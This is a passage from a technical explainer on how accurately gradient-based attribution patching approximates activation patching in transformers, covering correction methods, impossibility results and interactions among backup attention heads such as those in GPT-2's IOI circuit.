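In some experiments, components with higher gradient scores tended to have smaller measured effects. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five copies of a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to keep track of nested brackets. McCann then replaced each of ten components with its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss. The correlation between the gradient estimates and the measured changes was negative in three of the five models (−0.63, −0.22 and −0.19) and positive in the other two (0.11 and 0.59).

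McCann's explanation is that a trained model sits near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and mostly noise. Using the loss as the behavior score probably made this worse. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer, and its slope with respect to the right answer's logit is −(1 − p). At p = 0.9999, the slope is −0.0001, no matter how badly the model would do without a given component. These models were more than 99.99% accurate, so the last softmax was itself saturated. An auditor can avoid this particular problem by scoring a difference between logits, which does not pass through that softmax.

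McCann also found almost no correlation (0.05) in Pythia-70m, a small general language model, where the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. Near-perfect accuracy cannot explain this, because no model predicts ordinary text that well. But the test covered only six components, each a whole layer, and replaced them with averages. It is therefore weak evidence about heads or neurons on closely matched prompts, where correlations are usually high. In either case, estimates that are all far smaller than a few directly measured effects are a warning sign.

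A gradient estimate can even have the wrong sign. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with activation patching, layer by layer, in models that control robots from images and written instructions. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, however, activation patching found a negative effect for directional perturbations, while the gradient method estimated a positive effect, the largest for any perturbation type. An auditor who tests only components with positive scores could therefore skip a cause whose estimate has the wrong sign, though one who ranks by absolute value would still test it.

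### The most and least exposed components

Zhang and Wang also measured typical errors for different kinds of components:

| What the auditor scores | Median error | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4–7% | GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4–6% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 33–35% | GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
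| Residual stream | 42–45% | GPT-2, Pythia-410M |
| Whole MLP block outputs | 46% | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

Replacing a neuron's input has the same effect as replacing its output, so an auditor can take advantage of the difference between the two rows for neurons by scoring the output, without losing any information.

The low error for attention heads does not extend to their queries and keys. Zhang and Wang scored each head's output, which comes after its softmax, whereas queries and keys go straight into the softmax and are the most exposed to saturation. Scoring only the outputs avoids saturation within the head, though later heads can still be saturated. However, it shows the auditor only that a head matters, not whether it matters because of where it attends or what it copies.

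The accuracy of gradient estimates is least predictable for whole layers. *RelP* reports correlations between gradient estimates and activation patching on IOI for eight models. For MLP blocks, they ranged from 0.006 in GPT-2 Large to 0.91 in Gemma-2-2B, and for the residual stream from 0.23 to 0.75. Correlations were generally higher for attention blocks, at least 0.88 in six models, but only 0.46 in GPT-2 Large and 0.40 in Qwen2-7B. One badly estimated layer can greatly lower such a correlation, so a value near zero does not mean that every layer's estimate is wrong. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were especially poor for the first MLP block, which acts as an extension of the token embedding.

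Gradients also save the least compute on whole layers. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP blocks, so patching each one across the whole prompt takes only 66 runs per pair of prompts.

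## Checking and correcting suspect gradient scores

An auditor who distrusts a component's gradient score can replace the component and measure the effect in one model run. Correcting the scores is therefore worthwhile only if a few extra passes can fix many of them. Some corrections target one cause of error, such as a saturated softmax, while others estimate the curvature that the gradient leaves out, whatever its source.

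### Recomputing the softmax and dropping layers

AtP*, the repaired version of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues proposed, changes the method in two ways. One addresses saturated attention. For queries and keys, AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

estimated effect = Σ (w − w′) · ∂Y/∂w

Here w is an attention weight on the clean input, w′ is its value after one query or key is replaced, and the sum runs over the weights that change. If component 4's logistic function were an attention weight, the weight would fall by 0.987. The behavior score changes by 4 per unit of weight, so the estimate would equal the exact effect, 3.95. This correction takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives on the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing.

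The other change, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the earlier case, the direct effect is 12.2 times the total effect, and a 9% error in the indirect effect brings the estimate to zero. If the total effect is 1 and the indirect effect all passes through one layer of a 32-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 12.2, so the final score is 12.2/31, or 0.39. This is below the true effect, but it moves the component up from the bottom of the ranking. The 32 extra backward passes take about as much compute as 64 model runs, which is little in a search over millions of neurons.

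Independent tests by Zhang and Wang found smaller gains. AtP* reduced the error on attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, and on neurons scored before the activation function from 35% to 34%. This is weak evidence about AtP* itself, because they had to write their own implementation and their description of GradDrop does not match the original.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one end of the replacement with the average slope along the way:

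score of component i = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) · average of ∇ᵢY(a′ + t(a − a′)) for t from 0 to 1

In practice, people average over perhaps five or ten values of t. What the score means depends on which components change along the path.

If only component i moves, the score equals the activation patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method is accurate but of little use in an audit, because each value of t takes a forward and a backward pass, while activation patching gives the exact number in a single forward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten values of t for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

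If all the components move together, each value of t takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole network. The scores then add up to the total change in the behavior score, a property called completeness. EAP-IG, the edge form, works this way. In the four-component example, five evenly spaced values of t give component 1 a score of 1, components 2 and 3 a score of 2 each, and component 4 a score of 3.96. An auditor with room for three components would correctly leave out component 1.

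Components 2 and 3 get credit because, along the path, each can only partly compensate for the other. A score of 2 therefore does not estimate the effect of replacing component 2 alone, which is zero. EAP-IG can disagree with activation patching without either being wrong. Its measured gains over EAP are uneven. In the MIB results, it clearly beat EAP on IOI for Qwen-2.5 but not for Llama-3.1.

A single gradient can also give a better estimate if the auditor computes it at the midpoint of the replacement. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this removes the second-order error without any second derivatives, leaving only a third-order error. In the query and key example from Edin and colleagues, where X falls from 3 to 0, the gradient at the start gave an estimate of 360. The gradient at X = 1.5 is 60, which gives 180, the exact effect. For component 4, the curve is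 steepest at the midpoint, so the estimate is 10, while the true effect is 3.95. In an audit, an overestimate is better than an underestimate because it leads only to one confirmation run. But a curve that is flat in the middle and steep near one end would still cause an omission.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Two methods keep the three passes of attribution patching but change how the backward pass computes derivatives. RelP replaces local derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of tracing a network's output to its inputs. One of its rules treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant. In the earlier example, where the stream changes from (3, 0) to (0, 3), this rule fixes the divisor at 3 and correctly predicts a change of (−1, 1) in the normalized vector. The ordinary gradient predicted (0, 1). For the MLP blocks of GPT-2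 Large, RelP raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

GIM, from Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through the softmax and normalization. It is meant for the cases described earlier, where the gradient shrinks because several positions supply the same information. Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error on attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6% in a general test. But on the five most important heads, it did worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. For IOI in GPT-2, the error rose from 18% to 55%.

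Zhang and Wang explain that GIM is designed to select edges that reproduce the behavior together, not to predict the effects of single patches. This explanation seems fair, because a method that credits components with backups should disagree with activation patching. An auditor could use GIM as a second ranking, with almost no extra computation, and examine the components it ranks much higher than the plain gradient does.

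### Adding the curvature back

Zhang and Wang's own repair keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a for the change in the activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

corrected effect = (a − a′) · ∇Y − ½ δᵀHδ

The full matrix H would be far too large to compute, but the formula uses only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP). To get it, the auditor computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result.

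The same quantity gives a warning sign, the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |first-order estimate|)

R is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. A value near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang flag components with R above 0.3.

For component 4, the first-order estimate is 0.27 and the second derivative with respect to the gate is −2.62. The gate changes by −1, so δᵀHδ is also −2.62 and R is about 4.9, far above the threshold. The correction raises the estimated drop by 1.31, from 0.27 to 1.58. The true drop is 3.95, so most of the error remains, but component 4 now ranks above component 1.

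A multi-step version divides the replacement into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each. Its error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K², but a small K can still give a poor answer. For component 4, two steps overshoot to 5.46, while five give 3.97.

The table gives Zhang and Wang's errors on the five most important heads, measured as before. Their results for integrated gradients move one head at a time:

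| Task and model | Gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| IOI, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Comparing numbers, GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
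| Factual recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |
| Factual recall, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The correction works well on IOI in most models. In Pythia-410M, a single step doubles the error because the replacements are too large for a second-order expansion. On factual recall, where the gradient was least accurate, even five steps barely help.

The last column makes the factual recall results hard to interpret. When only one head moves, integrated gradients should converge on the activation patching effect, yet its error is 41% for Gemma-2-2B and 64% for Pythia-410M. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was slightly higher with 35 points than with ten, which suggests that using too few points may not be the cause. Some of the error Zhang and Wang report may therefore come from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch in how they computed the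 estimates and the reference effects. If so, correcting the gradient would not remove that part of the error, and the plain gradient may be more accurate on factual recall than its reported error suggests.

### How well the reliability score works

Zhang and Wang tested R on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see whether it could identify estimates that were off by more than 50%. At the threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (its recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (its precision), so a flag is a weak reason for suspicion. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, but only about 3% of the unflagged ones, so an unflagged score is fairly safe.

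The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher R than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.70. But when Zhang and Wang grouped components into quarters, either by the size of the replacement or by true effect, the AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest.

The likely explanation is division by numbers close to zero. If a component's activation hardly changes, its first-order estimate and its true effect are both tiny, so R and the percentage error are ratios of tiny numbers and can take almost any value. The overall AUC includes these components, as well as comparisons between components in different quarters. An auditor can't sort components by true effect without patching them first, but can compute how much each activation changes from the two forward passes. It makes sense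 to ignore R for components that barely change and to rank the rest by the size of the correction, ½|δᵀHδ|, because a large R doesn't matter when the effect is negligible.

### Why a direct patch is usually cheaper

Zhang and Wang propose computing R for all components and correcting only those it flags. This saves computation only for the multi-step correction, because R already contains the Hessian-vector product that the one-step correction requires.

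More seriously, the correction takes more compute than the measurement it approximates. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component for a one-step correction, equivalent to about four model runs, and ten for a five-step correction, equivalent to about 20. Patching the component takes one run and gives the exact effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 patches, because patches are easy to run in batches. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a multi-step correction of 256 neurons took 132 to 170 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds.

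Zhang and Wang's answer is that one Hessian-vector product can serve all components at once. On Pythia-410M, the correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt for every component together, against 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But if δ includes the changes to all components, the entry for component i is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over every other component j

Only the first term belongs in the correction. The others are interactions, which can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues measured them in Qwen3-8B on IOI. With all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of the interaction terms (the square root of the sum of their squares) was 77 times the size of the first term for the median head.

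Giving each component's δ a random sign makes the interactions cancel on average, but the remaining noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of products. Reducing it to the size of the wanted term would take about 6,000 (77²) products, whereas patching every head takes 1,152 runs.

The four-component example shows what the batched correction measures instead. "Total" covers all components together and excludes the two forward passes that every method needs.

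| Method | Component 1 | Components 2 and 3 | Component 4 | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1 | 0 each | 3.95 | 1 per component |
| Attribution patching | 1 | 0 each | 0.27 | 2 in total |
| Midpoint gradient, all moving | 1 | 2 each | 10 | 3 in total |
| Integrated gradients, all moving, five points | 1 | 2 each | 3.96 | 15 in total |
| One-step correction, separate | 1 | 0 each | 1.58 | about 4 per component |
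| One-step correction, batched | 1 | 2 each | 1.58 | about 4 in total |

The batched correction gives components 2 and 3 each half of their joint effect, as integrated gradients does. It estimates the effect of a single patch poorly, but it could provide a useful second ranking when there are too many components to patch, which is probably its best use in an audit. If a component is already under suspicion, the auditor should run the patch instead.

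Accurate scores seem to help when an auditor selects many edges together. On the MIB benchmark, the five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5, the gap between circuit and model was 0.027 with the correction, compared with 0.086 with EAP and 0.070 with EAP-IG. Because Zhang and Wang computed these scores separately for each edge, the results show the benefit of accuracy but not that the correction saves compute. The results also support Mueller and colleagues' explanation for the poor result of exact patching on the multiple-choice task.

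### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues designed their next method, Guided-AP, to limit computation. It uses no second derivatives and runs a fixed number of exact patches, partly to confirm the largest estimates and partly to determine how the remaining estimates go wrong.

On a single prompt, with a budget of 256 patches per layer, it works as follows:

1. Rank the components by the size of their gradient estimates and divide the ranking into eight equal groups.
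2. Patch 64 components, eight chosen at random from each group, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the components with the largest estimates.

This helps because many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error across a layer's neurons by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual recall, compared with spending the same time confirming the largest estimates. The reductions were 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The sample must be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the 256 largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings, because the components with the largest estimates are not typical.

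These gains matter less to an auditor than they appear, because adding one number to every unmeasured estimate hardly changes their order, so a missed component mostly keeps its rank. Guided-AP and plain confirmation both found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The estimates were also accurate before correction. In a subset of the Gemma prompts, the plain gradient's total error was under 2% of the total effect.

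A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts, so it can change how the components rank. With 1,600 exact measurements spread over 50 prompts, it reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured components mainly on prompts where the estimates were large.

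Where the correction did help, the analysis had to cover roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before the benefit justified the extra computation. An auditor with only a few dozen prompts that trigger a suspected behavior would do better to use that computation for direct patches.

### A limit on what scores can predict

Even with an accurate score, an auditor may not be able to answer their question. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes in its input. The theorem covers input features, but the same reasoning applies to components.

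It applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. Linearity means that the scores of a sum of functions are the sums of their scores. If the output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score then depends only on its own term. The theorem has two further conditions:

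- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, roughly one that includes piecewise linear functions with enough pieces. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The question concerns changes within a neighborhood of the input, and the baseline that the scores compare against lies at least partly outside it.

Under these conditions, any test that uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behavior in the neighborhood is no better than a coin flip in the worst case. Its rates of correct positive and correct negative answers then add up to at most 1.

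The proof relies on a complete score being tied to the endpoints of the path. Two functions can behave differently near the input and still have the same total change if the difference is offset farther away. For example, integrated gradients gives component 4 a score of 3.95, and would give the same score to a component whose term was 3.95 times its gate. Reducing the gate from 1 to 0.9 lowers component 4's term by only 0.05, but lowers the other component's by 0.39. An auditor who planned to weaken a component slightly, instead of replacing it, could not tell from the scores which one would respond more.

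The plain gradient gets this case right because it does not depend on the endpoints. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can succeed when the changes are small enough. For component 4, the gradient works well only for small changes, and integrated gradients works well only for full replacement.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that the scores fail for some models in the class, but not that they fail for most trained networks. It also covers only what someone can infer from the scores alone, whereas an auditor with access to the model can run tests on it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Activation patching does this for questions about replacing a single component.

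Later theory has mostly extended this pessimism. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random noise. By this standard, a gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function can still do almost anything elsewhere.

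Günther and colleagues also identify conditions under which gradients become informative, such as when the function is known to have small gradients and low curvature, or when the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region, not just at one point. Their results are for models of tabular data, but the partial replacements described earlier can give an auditor similar evidence for a single component.

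## Why testing components one at a time misses backups and joint effects

Even if attribution patching were corrected to match activation patching exactly, an auditor of the four-component network would still miss nearly half of the behavior. Activation patching gives the components effects of 1, 0, 0 and 3.95, which add up to 4.95, but replacing all four together lowers the score by 8.95. The missing 4 comes from components 2 and 3, which are backups for each other.

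Activation patching measures each of these effects correctly. The trouble is that it is a one-at-a-time test.

### The case against one-at-a-time designs

Statisticians have long known the weaknesses of such tests, but most people who build simulations still use them. Saltelli and Annoni tried to settle the matter with a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Suppose a simulation has k uncertain inputs, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that all their combinations fill a k-dimensional cube. An analyst starts at the center and moves one input at a time to its minimum and maximum. Every test point then lies in the middle of a face, on the surface of the largest ball that fits inside the cube. For even k, that ball fills a fraction

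(π/4)^(k/2) / (k/2)!

of the cube. This is 79% in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Most of the remaining space is toward the corners, where several inputs are far from their normal values at once. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs.

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore the input space properly.

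The volume figures are less informative than they seem, since a thousand random points don't fill a ten-dimensional cube either. Changing one input at a time is inadequate if the model behaves near the corners in ways that those single changes can't predict. When the effects of the inputs simply add up, testing the corners reveals nothing new.

Each component in a patching experiment is either original or replaced, so every state is a corner. Activation patching tests only the corner where every component is original and the neighboring corners, where one component is replaced. With 20 components, that is 21 of about a million states. These are enough to measure component 4, because its term adds to the others even though its response is curved, but they aren't enough for components 2 and 3.

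Gradients have the same limitation. The 2017 preprint of Saltelli and colleagues' paper classifies derivatives as one-at-a-time tests even when an analyst computes them all at once with the adjoint method, which is essentially what a backward pass does. According to the preprint, modelers keep using one-at-a-time tests because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved, and because a simulation is more likely to crash when many inputs move together. Both reasons apply to patching, where the equivalent of a crash is an unrealistic state, but an auditor who disables many components together puts the network in such a state anyway.

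### Testing from both ends

An auditor can learn a good deal more by running the one-at-a-time test twice, from opposite corners. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) develops this idea for models of nuclear accidents. In the terms of an audit, each component i gets three numbers:

- individual effect = Y(all original) − Y(only i replaced)
- total effect = Y(only i original) − Y(all replaced)
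- interaction = total effect − individual effect

The total effect of component i is everything it contributes to the change between the two corners, alone and jointly with others. For k components, the two tests take 2(k + 1) runs. In the paper's example, a model of a coolant accident in a research reactor, interactions dominated the estimated frequency of core damage, and including them changed the rankings considerably.

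In the four-component network, testing from both ends reveals the backups:

| Component | Individual effect | Total effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 0 |

Noising measures the individual effects, and denoising measures the total effects. In a transformer this correspondence is only approximate, because the components after a restored one recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream instead of keeping their replacement values. If components 2 and 3 were both necessary, only noising would detect them.

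A gradient version is also possible. Attribution patching already runs the model on both inputs, so computing a second gradient on the replacement input adds only one backward pass. In the example, this version gives scores of 1, 4, 4 and 0.27. These scores reveal the backups but still underestimate the saturated component.

Some joint effects show up in neither test. Suppose three components together add 4 to the score whenever at least two of them keep their original activations. Replacing one of them changes nothing, and neither does restoring one after replacing all three, so every component scores zero in both directions. The 2009 paper warns that interactions can cancel in this way, but only for models whose output sometimes rises and sometimes falls as an input increases. This example shows that the problem can also occur when restoring a component never lowers the score.

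The auditor can check the individual effects without further measurements by comparing their sum with the total change in the score between the two inputs, which is already known. In the three-component case, the change is 4 and the sum is 0. A match is less informative than a mismatch, because an early head's effect includes its effect through later heads. This double counting can hide a shortfall caused by backups.

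### What a patching effect contains

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive a similar split for transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They start from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that goes around it. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries the outputs of earlier components past any component an experimenter patches, and the other heads in the same layer add their outputs alongside. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around the component its bypass.

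Denoising measures what they call the pure indirect effect:

pure indirect effect = Y(replacement input, i restored) − Y(replacement input)

Noising, the usual form of activation patching, measures the same effect plus an interaction:

Y(clean) − Y(clean, i replaced) = pure indirect effect + interaction

The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when its bypass comes from the clean input instead of the replacement input. For component 2, the pure effect is 4, the interaction is −4 and the patching effect is 0. (The interaction has the opposite sign in the 2009 paper, which subtracts in the other direction.) "Pure" is a technical term and doesn't mean that the pure effect is a better measure of importance.

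Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that

interaction = δᵢᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δᵢ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives averaged over the region between the four states. The gradient's main error was δᵢᵀHδᵢ, the curvature along the component's own replacement. Correcting that error doesn't remove the interaction, which depends on how the component and its bypass affect the score together.

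The formula implies that interactions should be small when the two prompts are close, because δᵢ and δ_B are then small. To test this, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in each model by noising and by denoising, using exact patching, and correlated the two rankings:

| Task and difference between prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word made singular or plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
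| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one word changed | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Comparing years, first year's ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names changed and none repeated | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| IOI, all names changed and none repeated | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Comparing years, first year's ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The results mostly fit, except on the gender bias task, where the correlation is only 0.6 even though the prompts differ very little. These correlations also cover every head, so they are weak evidence about the top of the ranking. Looking at individual heads is better for that.

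### Interactions in the IOI circuit

In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 Small's ability to complete IOI sentences to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Several earlier heads detect that the other name has appeared twice, and S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the name movers' attention to that name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all these heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The replacement prompt in each pair used new names and repeated none of them.

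| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Patching effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | Detects the repeated name | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 62 | 7 |

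L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but almost 90% of that effect disappears when the rest of the network runs on the clean input. Replacing L9H6 in the intact model slightly improves the behavior. An auditor who tested only the components with large positive effects would therefore leave out L9H6, even though it copies the right name.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. Its top 26 heads include only one of the nine that detect the repeated name, because restoring one such head does little when no name repeats and the heads it works with have not been restored. One of the eight it misses is L4H11, which attribution patching also underestimated in Zhang and Wang's test. An auditor who can run patching in both directions should probably combine the two lists.

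Using more similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but they are still incomplete. When the prompts differ only by swapped names, the interactions nearly vanish. However, both prompts then contain a repeated name, and patching ranks four of the heads that detect the repetition, including L5H5, outside the top 26.

### Effects of removing heads together

When an auditor replaces several components at once, interactions between them come in as well. For two components A and B,

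joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction of components 2 and 3 is 4. A positive value means each component matters more when the other is removed, as with backups, while a negative value means each matters less, which is typical of components that work in sequence. In the IOI circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repeated name have negative cross-interactions. For example, replacing L8H6 and L5H5 together lowers the logit difference by about 1.8, although their separate effects add up to 2.3. The joint effect of a larger group also includes a term for every subset of three or more components.

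Backups also occur outside attention heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that, on a task of comparing years, removing one early MLP block of GPT-2 Small lowered the score by 0.37 and removing only the next block lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, about a quarter more than the two separate drops combined.

The IOI circuit is the best-known case of backup heads. Wang and colleagues found them by disabling the three name movers together and then measuring the remaining heads. They labeled eight as backups because their direct effects exceeded a threshold, and described four of these as similar to name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how the effect of each one changes when the name movers are gone:

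| Backup head | Similar to a name mover | Interaction with its bypass | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | no | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H2 | no | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L10H6 | yes | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L11H9 | no | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L9H7 | no | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| L10H1 | yes | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L9H0 | yes | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
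| L10H10 | yes | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Only about half of the eight heads behave like backups in this test. Three of the four that resemble name movers have about the same effect before and after the removal. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the removal, not by how much it had grown, so a head that already had some effect could qualify. They also counted only direct effects and replaced heads with their average activations, so the two studies measure slightly different things.

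The table also weakens one of the paper's main claims, that patching misses backup heads because negative interactions suppress their effects. L11H2 changes most when the name movers are removed, but its interaction with its bypass is almost zero. L10H10 has the most negative interaction and doesn't change. You can't tell which heads a given head backs up from a single number that combines its interactions with the whole network.

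An auditor also can't assume that disabling more components always weakens a behavior further. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing just the circuit had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads reverses when the circuit is replaced. With the circuit intact, replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they contribute to the correct answer. Once the circuit has been replaced, replacing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so at that point they push the output toward the wrong name.

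### Why compiled test models hide the problem

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers they built themselves, so that they know the correct circuit. The tool Tracr builds such transformers by compiling a short program into the weights. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs from a standard collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

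This follows from how Tracr arranges the residual stream, where each variable of the program has its own set of directions. Each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching a component affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the two inputs, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects add up, which is the only case where a one-at-a-time test is complete. A method that finds every component in a compiled model may therefore miss backups in a trained one.

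### Ye's sorting and reversal experiments

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, looked for missed components in small trained models. Ye trained ten transformers to reverse lists of three to seven numbers and ten to sort them. Each transformer had 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLP blocks). Ye then tested the models on longer lists, at lengths where a model still got 20 to 75% of the lists exactly right. Ye scored each component in two ways, by the norm of the loss gradient with respect to its weights and by the drop in accuracy when Ye replaced its output with that output's average.

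The rank correlation between the gradient and accuracy-drop scores averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.11 to 0.73. Ye called components "hidden heroes" if they ranked at least six places higher by accuracy drop than by gradient, and found 33 across the sorting models and seven across the reversal models. In the sorting model with the negative correlation, removing the top two hidden heroes cut accuracy from 65% to 33%, while removing the two most overrated components raised it to 68.5%.

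On lists of the length used in training, removing the overrated components lowered one sorting model's accuracy by 39 points, but none of the other eight that Ye tested lost more than six.

These correlations are weak evidence about attribution patching, because the norm of a weight gradient leaves out the activation difference.

Removing two hidden heroes together is more relevant here, but it doesn't show that they were backups for each other. To show that, the 32-point loss would have to be larger than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, and Ye does not make that comparison.

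Removing two components together can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects even if neither backs up the other, because accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. Suppose the right answer leads the next candidate by 3 logits, and two components each add 2 logits to that lead. Removing either one reduces the lead to 1, which doesn't change the answer. Removing both reduces it to -1, so the model answers wrongly, even though the effects on the logits are exactly additive. An auditor can avoid this kind of false interaction by measuring logit differences instead of accuracy.

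### Interactions as a diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. They point to epidemiology, where interactions are often informative. In one study, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older people, so an average over both groups would have been misleading. In a network, a large interaction suggests that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on the state of other components, so a ranking by single effects may be incomplete.

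The measurement takes one extra run per component, for the denoising direction, and also gives a rough idea of what a head does. In the IOI circuit, name movers have large pure effects and negative interactions. Heads that supply information to others have pure effects near zero and positive interactions. Two heads that push toward the wrong name have negative pure effects.

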